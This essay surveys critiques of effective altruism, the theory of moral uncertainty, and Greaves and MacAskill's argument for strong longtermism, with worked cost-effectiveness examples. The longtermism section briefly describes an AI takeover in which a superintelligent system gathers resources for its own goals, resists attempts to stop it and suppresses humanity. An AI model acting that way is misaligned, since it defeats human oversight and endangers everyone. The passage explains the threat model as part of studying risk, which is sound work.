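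Srinivasan also doubts that MacAskill's method can handle large questions. To work out whether an Oxford student should go into politics, he noted that roughly one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs, and he put the expected value of her trying at £8 million. Srinivasan asks what number he would give for becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. He would have to estimate the value of a world nobody has seen, and the less certain the figures, the more he would have to rely on common sense, as everyone else does.

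Gabriel's case is more detailed and friendlier, since he thinks the movement deserves support. Part of it concerns values. A donor can fund either a scheme that lifts literate men in towns out of poverty or one that does the same for illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are worse off and harder to help. If the first scheme produces more well-being, a utilitarian will always choose it, and the worst-off people will keep losing out.

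MacAskill's definition allows donors to avoid this problem by giving extra weight to gains for the worst-off. If the same money would give a man 10 units of well-being or a worse-off widow 7, a donor who counts gains to the worst-off one and a half times would score the widow's gain at 10.5 and choose to help her.

Gabriel's sweatshop case is harder for effective altruism to accommodate. Campaigners ask a donor to back safety laws that will prevent deaths in factories but also reduce the number of jobs. Gabriel believes most effective altruists would refuse, even if they had no better use for the money. He objects that everyone else's higher income then depends on some workers being maimed and killed. Side constraints forbid the donor from maiming workers herself, but they don't settle whether she should pay to stop a factory owner from doing it. MacAskill concedes that the movement is unlikely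 to work on an injustice if leaving it in place would do more good. Someone who thinks we have a special reason to fight injustice therefore disagrees with him about values.

The rest of Gabriel's case is about method, where he finds three biases:

- *Towards what trials can test.* You can randomise villages but not a national campaign. Gabriel suspects that this is why GiveWell's top charities were nearly all fighting tropical diseases when he wrote.
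- *Towards what the numbers capture.* Condoms prevent more harm from HIV per dollar than drugs do. But most countries with epidemics have refused to leave the sick untreated, and Gabriel thinks one reason is that people value the hope of treatment.
- *Towards experts.* Contractors may build a better village water system than the villagers would. But villagers who build their own learn skills, and may look after it for longer.

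Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), researchers in the movement, thought this a caricature. They answered in *Effective altruism* that the movement is much broader in its ethics, causes and methods than Gabriel allows. Gabriel had noted, though, that GiveWell was moving away from a single health measure and that others were starting to study advocacy.

### The replies

The main reply is that if political change would do more good than bed nets, effective altruists should work for it. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that critics cannot avoid this reply, because a critic who thinks reform does more good is applying effective altruism, and one who wants reform even when it would do less good holds an implausible view. Srinivasan partly agrees, saying that effective altruism might turn out to support an anti-capitalist revolution. *Capitalism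 and the very long term* takes up her suggestion and argues for a form of anticapitalism on the grounds of long-term welfare.

McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, answers the charge of individualism. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes, so he can decide only what he will do. He may spend his time on politics, but he has to consider how likely he is to make a difference. He argues that some people should push for reform while others relieve suffering now, and that nobody blames a doctor who treats the war wounded for failing to abolish war. McMahan was also annoyed by the mocking tone of the reviews. A post on the movement's forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, was kinder to Srinivasan, calling her piece some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time.

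MacAskill adds that effective altruists already do political work, including grants for freer migration, campaigns for better voting systems, and pressure on supermarkets and fast-food chains to stop using eggs from caged hens. These are real examples, though the advice to Downing Street and the World Bank that he also lists is weaker evidence. The spending on political work is less impressive. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving), spent $10 million on criminal justice reform, compared with $118 million on global health and development.

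Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, goes further and argues that giving time to politics is usually wrong. Freiman imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake. You can be a lifeguard and save several of them, or you can help build a fence round the lake, where your effort will make no difference because there are far too many builders or far too few. Freiman thinks you should clearly be a lifeguard, and that voting and campaigning are like building the fence.

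The story assumes what Freiman needs to prove, that her effort will make no difference, but nobody knows that in advance. MacAskill's case for voting was that a tiny chance of tipping the balance can be worth a lot, so he can't use Freiman's defence without giving up that argument.

### Bed nets against debt relief

An example shows how much of the dispute survives. Suppose a foundation has $10 million. At Freiman's figure of $5,000 a life, it can save 2,000 people by buying bed nets. Or it can pay for a campaign to cancel a poor country's debts. All the figures for the campaign are invented:

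- If it succeeds, the government has an extra $200 million a year for ten years.
- Half of that, $1 billion in total, goes on health care.
- The health care saves one life for every $10,000, or 100,000 lives.

The campaign saves more people in expectation than the nets if the money raises its chance of success by more than 2 percentage points, since 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000. An increase of 5 points would save 5,000 people in expectation, and an increase of 1 point would save 1,000. Berkey is right that effective altruism has no built-in preference for nets, since it would recommend the campaign at 5 points and the nets at 1.

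But the foundation can't learn from a trial whether the true figure is 5 points or 1. An analyst who trusts only well-tested numbers will leave the campaign off the list, which in practice treats its chance of success as zero. Freiman does something similar when he asks radical critics to show that anti-capitalist politics would have done more good than the $2 billion GiveWell has raised, which he says will save over 200,000 lives. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure that politics works better, but failing to meet it doesn't show that politics works worse.

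Small donors face a further problem. Suppose that instead of one foundation there are 2,000 people with $5,000 each, and that the campaign has a 5 per cent chance of success if it gets the full $10 million and no chance otherwise. If only one of them gives to it, the gift achieves nothing, so each of them sensibly buys nets. Together they save 2,000 people, when they could have saved 5,000 in expectation. Freiman discusses a puzzle of this kind from the philosopher Alexander Dietz, who thinks it shows that groups have duties of their own. Freiman prefers a contract in which everyone pledges $5,000 and the campaign gets the money only if pledges reach $10 million. If they fall short, each donor gets the money back with a $200 bonus. That would work if someone sets it up and pays for the bonuses. A rich foundation doesn't need such a contract because it can give the full $10 million itself.

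The example also shows why Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, tells critics to examine the movement's working assumptions rather than its principles. One of these assumptions is diminishing returns, the idea that the first money spent on a problem does more good than later money. This is reasonable for nets if they go first to the places with the most malaria, but badly wrong for a campaign in which the first $9 million achieves nothing.

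Effective altruists spend heavily on preventing human extinction, where any one grant has a small and unmeasurable chance of mattering, so none of this shows that they dislike long shots. Gabriel and McElwee (2019), in *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, think the real explanation is a wish to stay politically neutral. MacAskill's own paper gives them some support. He considers a campaign for an international law against buying natural resources from dictators, and dismisses its chance of success as "astronomically low" without giving an estimate, although he was willing to estimate a student's chances of entering Parliament. His better reason is that even a successful campaign would take decades, and extreme poverty will probably have shrunk by then.

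The delay matters for debt relief too. Berkey points out that reform often comes too late for people who are poor today, so choosing it means leaving them without help for the sake of others later. A child who would die of malaria this year gains nothing from a debt cancelled in ten years. Many of the critics think work to prevent extinction is misguided, but Berkey can't see what principle would put their own reforms, which are also unlikely to succeed, ahead of both that work and bed nets.

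## Moral Uncertainty: how to act without knowing which ethics is right

A donor choosing between bed nets and debt relief could know every fact about both and still be stuck, because she doesn't know whether we have a special reason to fight injustice. She faces moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct rather than about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask what she should do while she remains unsure. The book builds on MacAskill's thesis and several papers. They knew of only one earlier modern book on the subject, though Catholic theologians had argued over a similar problem from the sixteenth century.

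They think most of us should be less sure of our moral views than we are. People who say they are 98 per cent certain of something are wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and we have no reason to think they do better in ethics.

In their simplest case, Jane can have foie gras or a vegetarian risotto for dinner and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter morally, but she isn't sure. The risotto is the better choice if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so it seems she should order it. Rosenqvist (2024), in a review of the book, gives another example. His neighbours wanted to kill some friendly rats, and he supposes that they were 99.9 per cent sure rats had no moral standing. They would never have put down poison that had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing a child, so he asks why they should accept the same chance that the rats they were killing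 mattered. The comparison is exact only if a rat that mattered would matter as much as a child, but even a much smaller value would give the neighbours some reason to reconsider.

### The central rule

The book calls the strength of the reasons for an act, according to a theory, its *choiceworthiness*. Your *credence* in a theory is how likely you think it is to be true, from 0 to 1. The rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which works like expected value, with credences in theories in place of the probabilities of outcomes:

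expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory *i* × choiceworthiness of A on theory *i*)

Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that eating meat is fine and worth +1, because you enjoy it, and 20 per cent confident that it is wrong and worth −10. Not eating it is worth 0 on both views.

- Eating meat: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2
- Abstaining: 0

So you should abstain even though you think eating meat is probably fine. With these stakes, you should eat meat only if your credence that it is wrong is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

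The rule can also recommend an act that every theory rejects. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Susan is sure that welfare should be added up, but thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

| Susan's choice | Only Anne's welfare counts | Both count equally | Expected choiceworthiness |
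|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on either view, so Susan knows it isn't the best option. But it avoids the risk of a serious wrong that comes with each alternative.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that it can be reasonable to gamble on moral truths, even though these are not matters of chance. They give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit is fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for the bet. They also imagine Sophie, who would never eat an animal that was a person and is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is missing a fact about chickens' minds or an understanding of what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before she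 could decide what to eat.

These arguments support treating moral doubt like any other doubt, but they give less support to the exact formula. The authors accept that anyone who favours extra caution about ordinary risks should build the same caution into the moral rule. MacAskill and Ord's *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), the paper behind this part of the book, notes that philosophers had often treated the rule as the default without much argument.

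### Following your favourite theory

A simpler policy is to follow whichever theory you think most likely. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. Its advantage is that you never need to compare one theory's stakes with another's, but in cases like Susan's it would mean risking a grave wrong to avoid a slight one.

It also depends on how you count theories. Suppose Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which tells her to kill one person to save ten, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, and gives each 30 per cent. The theory that forbids the killing is now her favourite, although she has learned nothing that bears on whether the killing is right.

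Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. This stops the arbitrary splitting but creates a worse problem. Suppose Tracy is 98 per cent confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure exactly how much more, so she has 1 per cent confidence in each of 98 versions. Her remaining 2 per cent is in utilitarianism, which is therefore her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when its recommendation is wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism. Gustafsson later suggested grouping together theories whose stakes can be compared. That would solve the problem only if the versions of prioritarianism can be compared with one another, and it is far from obvious that they can.

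### Comparing the stakes

The +1 and −10 in the meat example came from different theories. If the second number had been −1, eating meat would have scored 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and it would have been the better choice. But a theory doesn't fix the size of its own numbers. If you multiply them all by ten, you have the same theory on a different scale, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Neither theory includes a way to convert its scale into the other's.

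Saving one life can't serve as a common unit for comparing utilitarianism and prioritarianism, even though both theories hold that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. The book shows why with an example in which a drug gives a patient nine more years and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length.

- If the patient is 16, the utilitarian counts a gain of 25 − 16 = 9 and the prioritarian √25 − √16 = 1.
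- If the patient is 64, the utilitarian still counts 9, but the prioritarian counts √73 − √64, or about 0.54.

One prioritarian unit is therefore worth nine utilitarian units in the first case and about seventeen in the second.

Other comparisons between theories look easy. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count will agree about the value of a human life, and can use that as their unit. MacAskill and his co-authors think such comparisons are often possible because choiceworthiness is a real quantity, independent of any one theory. Where no comparison is possible, they borrow from the study of elections and treat theories as voters, each weighted by your credence in it.

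### Theories that only rank

Some moral theories rank acts without specifying how much worse one is than another. Kant thought murder worse than lying, and lying worse than failing to help someone in need, but it is hard to say which gap is bigger. For theories like this, the book recommends the Borda count. With three options, the one a theory ranks first gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets 0, and you multiply these points by your credence in the theory.

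Julia, a judge, is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. A retrial would also clear him, but later and with less risk of a riot. She has some credence in each of three moral theories.

| Verdict | Utilitarian (35%): convict, retry, acquit | Common sense (34%): retry, acquit, convict | Deontological (31%): acquit, retry, convict | Total |
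|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Retry | 35 | 68 | 31 | 134 |
| Acquit | 0 | 34 | 62 | 96 |

Her favourite theory would have her convict an innocent man. The Borda count picks the retrial, which all three theories rank first or second.

Political scientists often dislike the Borda count because voters can manipulate it by misstating their preferences, but this objection doesn't apply to moral theories. Its other faults are harder to dismiss. Removing a losing option can change the winner, and so can splitting one option in two. In one of the book's examples, flicking a railway switch to save five people wins, but no longer wins once it is split into flicking the switch left and flicking it right. *Moral Uncertainty* fixes the second fault by giving each option a "size", so that the two flicks share the size of the original. The sizes are stipulated in the book's examples,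 but they aren't given in real decisions. The book tentatively accepts the first fault for the sake of a rule people can use.

### Theories with scales that don't match

Many moral theories measure how far apart options are, but on scales that can't be compared. For these theories, *Moral Uncertainty* equalises the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores are spread, by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

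Suppose two theories are equally likely. The first scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 90 and 100. If you average the raw scores, C comes first with 50 to B's 49.5, but only because the second theory uses bigger numbers. Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, about 4.5 for the first and 45 for the second, gives roughly 2.2, 2 and 0 on the first theory and 0, 2 and 2.2 on the second. B now has the highest average, 2, against 1.1 for each of the others.

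The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed scaling moral theories so that their best options all have equal value, and so do their worst. The book objects that this gives too much power to theories that sort acts into only two classes. Suppose you have 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people in agony, and 1 per cent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If Lockhart's method covers all possible choices, a lie becomes as bad as the ten billion in agony, and the method forbids lying even to save your family from a murderer. Equalising the theories' variance instead shrinks the gap in value between the acts the absolutist theory permits and those it forbids.

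The authors tentatively prefer to equalise variance only across the options in front of you. When there are just two, this makes the gap between them the same size on every theory that ranks one above the other. The option favoured by the more probable side is then always chosen. In the meat example, you eat the meat because the view in favour has 80 per cent of your credence and the view against has 20 per cent. The Borda count gives the same result. A less probable theory can therefore override a more probable one in a choice between two options only if you can compare their stakes.

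Ord has since worked on an alternative that avoids this. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), he and Toby Newberry imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates can bargain. In the version Ord and Newberry prefer, a motion's chance of passing equals its share of the vote, so even a small group of delegates has something to trade. Delegates who care intensely about animals could give way on taxes and charity in return for votes against factory farming. The minority view would then have most influence on the issues that matter most by its own standards, and nobody would have to convert its scale into another theory's. But you would have to predict the result of an imaginary negotiation, which depends on the rules of the parliament and on which decisions can be traded.

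### When one theory takes over

If you can compare stakes across theories, a theory with enormous stakes may dominate the sum. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth +9.99, but he gives 1 per cent credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The sum for lying is then minus infinity, and would be even if his credence in that theory were one in a billion. But Doug should also give some tiny credence to a theory on which letting ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then score minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them. Large finite stakes can cause similar trouble, for example in population ethics.

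MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven would also outweigh everything else, and that whatever solves one problem will probably solve the other. This shows that the problem is no worse for moral uncertainty than for ordinary decision theory, but they admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution for either. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as if they only ranked acts, so that the Borda count can limit their influence. That would help Doug, though an absolutist might object that it discards the theory's central claim, that some acts are infinitely worse than others.

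### Does moral doubt change what we should do?

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects the project altogether. She argues that if moral uncertainty changed what we should do, people who did wrong because they held a false moral view would be blameless. She concludes that, because they are not blameless, we should do what morality actually requires, however unsure we are.

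The book agrees that sincerity is no excuse, and that Hitler would be to blame even if he was certain he was right. But Susan has studied all the evidence and arguments she could find, and nobody could fairly ask more of her. Harman thinks failing to see an act as wrong is a way of not caring enough about what makes it wrong. That is plausible for a tyrant but much less so for a conscientious doctor. Even if Harman is right about blame, Susan can't use the advice to do whatever morality requires, because she doesn't know what it requires.

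Brian Weatherson, another sceptic, objects that good people care about the needy and about keeping promises, and that caring about "rightness" as such is a kind of fetish. The book replies that people can care about both rightness and these other things, and that Weatherson himself allows someone to hold back from an act because it might be cowardly.

Weatherson also warns of a regress. If you can doubt your moral theory, you can doubt the rule for handling that doubt, and so on. MacAskill and his co-authors answer that people run out of doubts after a few levels, and that every theory of rational choice has to stop somewhere. They accept that their own rule will sometimes apply to people who don't believe in it. This concession helps Harman, who can ask why morality can't also apply to people who doubt it.

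### How reviewers received it

Rosenqvist, writing in the journal *Utilitas*, was "highly impressed" and called the book an excellent introduction. But he doubted that theories which only rank acts need their own rule, and would rather ask their supporters to revise them to fit the central formula. That would make the method much simpler, but a Kantian would have to put a number on how much worse murder is than lying, and she may think no such number exists. On the effective altruism forum, Fin Moorhouse, who later wrote with MacAskill, praised the book for its "significant practical implications for effective altruists".

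### What a view can do without being believed

One of those implications concerns Singer's argument that we ought to give most of our spare money away. Giving is permissible whether or not Singer is right, but MacAskill and his co-authors think a small credence in his argument is not necessarily enough to oblige you to give, because if he is wrong, you may have better reason to spend the money on yourself or your family.

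So they estimate the stakes, using a figure of about $3,200 to save a child's life. Most of us think it would be wrong to keep $3,200 if spending it would spare a child in front of us a one in ten chance of drowning. If Singer is right that distant children matter as much, giving the money is then at least ten times as important as keeping it would be if he is wrong. Anyone with at least 10 per cent credence in his view should therefore give. We are less sure that keeping the money is wrong when it would reduce the risk by only one in a hundred, so someone with less than 1 per cent credence in Singer's view may perhaps keep it. They call this estimate very rough, but it shows that MacAskill needs much less agreement from his readers than Singer did.

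He can argue for the interests of future generations in the same way. If a government thinks people in the next century might count as much as voters do now, and the stakes are large and comparable, that may be reason enough to tax carbon, even if the government isn't convinced.

The method also limits what a utilitarian may do for the greater good. Someone considering stealing from her neighbour to buy bed nets may think side constraints are probably a mistake, but she still has to weigh the chance that they are real and the theft would be gravely wrong.

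## The case for strong longtermism, step by step

Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about the things we do now is how they affect the far future. By the far future they mean everything from a surprisingly distant date onwards, perhaps a hundred years from now.

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the future could contain an enormous number of people, that those people's well-being matters as much as ours, and that some things we can do now would have lasting effects. They conclude that the best of these actions would do far more good, in expectation, than anything we can do for people alive today. The paper first appeared in 2019, and they revised it before its publication in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

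### Two clauses and a ratio

Most of the argument is axiological, meaning that it concerns which options are better. Deontic claims, about what we ought to do, need a further argument. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, define axiological strong longtermism by two clauses, which they apply to the most important decisions people face today:

1. "Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future."
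2. Every near-best option also does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill consider how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a graduate should choose. They judge each option by its prospects at the time of choosing, and they measure its benefit against wasting the money. Their claim is only comparative, so bed nets can do a great deal of good and still do far less than something else.

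Greaves and MacAskill derive the clauses from a simpler condition, the benefit ratio, rather than checking them directly, which would mean ranking every option. The condition holds when the most good we can do for the far future, without harming the near future on balance, is many times the most we can do for the near future. For example, if the best we can do for the near future is worth 10 units, and some option that does no net harm to the near future is worth 100 units to the far future, the far-future benefit is ten times as large.

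- The best option overall must be worth at least 100.
- Any option that achieves 90 per cent of the best is worth at least 90.
- No more than 10 of those units can come from the near future.
- At least 80 must therefore come from the far future, eight times the most that the near future could contribute.

That establishes the second clause. In general, if the ratio is n and an option falls short of the best by at most a fraction ε, its far-future benefit is at least (1 − ε)n − 1 times its near-future benefit.

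The first clause also follows, since 80 units is 80 per cent of the 100 available, but only if we first rule out options that do net harm in the near future. An option worth 200 to the far future and −150 to the near future would be a poor choice overall, but if it were included, the best options overall would no longer be near-best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill call the restriction innocuous. It probably is for decisions about spending money, but it means the first clause doesn't cover policies that sacrifice present people for the sake of future people.

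The 2019 version went further, claiming that in "a wide class of decision situations" the best option is one of a fairly small group with the best long-run effects, and that short-run effects do little more than break ties. The 2021 version dropped the claim about ties, limited the thesis to the most important decisions, and used a whole society as its main example instead of Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000. The headline claim remained, and Greaves and Tarsney quote the same wording from a 2023 draft in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

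The narrower thesis is easier to defend, but it is somewhat circular. Greaves and MacAskill count the decisions it covers as the most important partly because of how much they affect the far future. A critic who doubts that we can affect the far future would count different decisions as the most important.

### Why effects need not fade

Most of what we do has no effects that anyone could predict a few centuries ahead. If expected effects shrink fast enough over time, the near future will always account for most of an action's expected value. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept it for some decisions.

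Their answer is the persistent state, a condition in which the world, once there, can be expected to stay for an extremely long time. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a version for general readers, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The wind rolls the ball about unpredictably, but if it drops into a hole it stays there. To make a lasting difference, you have to change the odds that the ball ends up in one hole rather than another, but you don't have to forecast every gust.

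An action today can therefore matter for a million years if the world might soon settle into one of two persistent states, one much better than the other, and the action makes the better one more likely. Human extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because humans are very unlikely to evolve again. Survival is also persistent, but less so, since a species that survives this century can still die out in the next.

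The other main examples involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. In a takeover, such a system gathers resources for its own goals, resists attempts to stop it, and kills or permanently suppresses humanity. In value lock-in, one set of values comes to govern the world for an extremely long time. An authoritarian leader could use an AI police force and army to crush every rival, then hand power to an AI successor with the same ideology. Software can copy itself indefinitely, so the regime wouldn't end when its founder died. The version for general readers adds climate change, which could permanently slow economic growth and drive species to extinction.

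This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that effects must fade as a matter of principle, but Greaves and MacAskill still need numbers to show how much a donor can shift the odds.

### How many people there could be

A typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years. If humanity did the same, with ten billion people living in each century, another 10¹⁴ people would live, or a hundred trillion. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and people might also settle other planets. Greaves and MacAskill also count digital life, meaning conscious AI systems, which they think could matter as much as humans. They take these figures for possible future lives from the researcher Toby Newberry:

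| Where civilisation lives | Biological life only | With digital life |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The *expected* number of future beings depends mostly on the largest scenarios, even if they are unlikely. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. A 0.1 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Solar System adds 10²⁴ beings to it.

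In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill used a single estimate of 10¹⁵ expected future lives. In 2021 they raised it to 10²⁴, which they think is still cautious, and added two lower estimates for readers who distrust speculation about space. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, comes from a one in a billion chance of settling the Solar System. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, excludes space settlement and digital life.

Even the restricted estimate could be too high, because it assumes that humanity lasts a million years on average. If we faced a 1 per cent chance of extinction in every century, we would last about a hundred centuries on average, and the expected number would be about 10¹².

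### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill use bed nets as their benchmark for near-future benefits. Nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on what a donor can achieve for people living now, and they set aside any effect nets might have in improving the far future. It would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence" if the best way to help people today were also the best way to help people in a million years.

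Their strongest case for the far future is work to make AI safe:

- They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, at least as bad as extinction, at 0.1 per cent, or 10⁻³.
- They estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove 1 per cent of that risk, or 10⁻².
- So $1 billion lowers the risk by 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.
- A gift of $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it lowers the risk by 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹².

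Multiplying 10⁻¹² by the expected number of future beings gives a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one. The same method gives the other rows here, all in lives per $100:

| Use of the money | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
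| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

For asteroids, Greaves and MacAskill use a 1 in 150 million chance that an undetected rock at least 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next century. They assume a 1 per cent chance that such an impact would cause human extinction, and that a warning would cut that risk by a twentieth. Finding the remaining rocks would cost up to $1.2 billion. For pandemics, they use a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the century and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce it by 1 per cent.

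On the main and low estimates, all three do better than bed nets. On the restricted estimate, asteroid detection does about 800 times worse than nets, and pandemic preparedness does slightly worse. Pandemic preparedness could easily come out ahead, since published estimates of the risk range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, and spending aimed at the worst pandemics should achieve more than general health spending.

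A reader who accepts only the restricted estimate must therefore rely on the case of AI, where Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence. They support their 0.1 per cent figure for existential risk with a survey of 352 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 per cent, fifty times higher. No comparable evidence supports the claim that $1 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk.

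If they are anywhere near right about that, though, the case for AI safety doesn't depend on a huge future population. If $100 reduces the risk by 10⁻¹², AI safety matches bed nets once we expect 25 billion future people, or two and a half centuries' worth. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what nets achieve. If the risk is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, that figure becomes 0.08, and AI safety beats nets even for someone who doesn't care about the far future at all. The case therefore depends much more on whether money can reduce the risk than on whether our descendants settle the galaxy.

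The estimates for asteroids show how much these calculations can depend on their assumptions. In the 2021 version for general readers, Greaves and colleagues describe a $20 billion deflection system that would halve a one in a million risk of an extinction-level impact. With 10¹⁴ future people, that comes to $400 per life saved, a tenth of the cost with bed nets. With the same number of future people, the figure for further detection in the academic paper, also from 2021, works out at more than $3 million per life. The two proposals differ, but most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how likely an asteroid is to kill everyone.

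Greaves and MacAskill name the numbers as one of the three weakest points in their case. The second is cluelessness, meaning that we can't tell, even in expectation, which of two actions has the better long-run effects. The third is fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a large benefit that is certain.

They also leave animals out of the near-future side, to avoid comparing species. By MacAskill's own earlier figure, $100 could spare 12,000 hens from battery cages. If sparing a hen is worth more than 1/120 as much as saving a human life, then on the restricted estimate, spending on hens does more good than even spending on AI safety.

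If every existing project turned out to be worse than bed nets, Greaves and MacAskill would fund research into better ones or invest the money until a good opportunity came along. Benjamin Franklin, for example, left £1,000 to Boston in 1790, and by 1990 it had grown to almost $5 million. To rule out these options, a critic has to be nearly certain that nothing useful can be done now and that nobody will find anything useful later, which is a lot to be certain of. But a fund that might help one day is not necessarily worth many times as much as a net, so this reply also depends on numerical estimates.

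### What the argument can do without

So far Greaves and MacAskill have assumed the total view, on which one population is better than another if its sum of well-being is greater. The case for preventing extinction depends on something like this view. If adding happy people doesn't make the world better, losing the chance to add trillions of them may be no great loss. But the future population would be large whether good or bad values were locked in, and anyone who thinks it matters how well people's lives go has reason to prevent a bad regime from ruling them forever. Even a pessimist who thinks the future will be bad on the whole has this reason, since a less cruel regime would still be an improvement.

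This reply is harder to combine with the restricted estimate. If an AI kills everyone and digital minds don't count, nobody is left whose life could go better. Someone who rejects the total view and sets aside digital life can therefore count only the catastrophes in which humans survive under bad rule. That lowers the figure of 100 lives per $100, but Greaves and MacAskill don't estimate by how much.

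Risk neutrality is easier to give up. Someone who is risk averse about how the world turns out gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes, as a homeowner does when buying fire insurance, so work to prevent catastrophes looks even better to them. A donor who worries that her own gift might achieve nothing would still prefer bed nets, but she is concerned more with her own record than with the world.

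Karri Heikkinen, discussing the 2019 version, thinks the argument is less robust than its authors claim, because it adds up tiny benefits to vast numbers of people. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety improves each future person's prospects by one chance in 100,000. A bed net reduces a child's risk of dying by roughly one in several hundred. If we should help whoever would individually gain most, the child comes first no matter how many future people there are. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists would do better to argue against such views than try to accommodate them.

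### Why later well-being has to count in full

Greaves and MacAskill call it nearly essential to assume that well-being doesn't count for less merely because it comes later. Economists say that someone who does discount later well-being in this way has a positive rate of pure time preference. Discounting money is different, because it makes sense if people will be richer later and an extra pound will do less for them. Allowing for the chance that nobody will be around is also different, and the expected numbers of future people already include it.

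If 100 million people are born every year for ever and we discount well-being by 1 per cent a year, everyone born more than a century from now together counts for about as much as 3.7 billion people today. At 10⁻¹² per $100, AI safety then saves the equivalent of 0.004 lives, about a seventh of what bed nets achieve, even though the future is infinite. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, it saves the equivalent of 0.09 lives, a little over three times what nets achieve, which is hardly a decisive margin.

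Greaves and colleagues argue against discounting by asking whether you would spare one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the two together count for about 0.8 of the one, so you should spare the one and let the two be tortured, which is very hard to accept.

Philosophers mostly reject discounting, but economists are more divided. In the survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent of experts on discounting favoured a rate at or close to zero, and the median among the rest was 1 per cent. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 that they knew of no moral philosopher who would defend discounting. By 2021 they had acknowledged that some think we may give extra weight to our own contemporaries, as we do to friends and family, but they doubted that this would justify a discount steep enough to defeat longtermism. The extra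 weight could still shrink the advantage of AI safety on the restricted estimate.

### Is the work still neglected?

"Neglectedness is crucial to the argument of this paper," Greaves and MacAskill write in a footnote. They aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. As evidence of neglect, they point out that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on the risks of superintelligence, and that it spent under $30 million a year on them.

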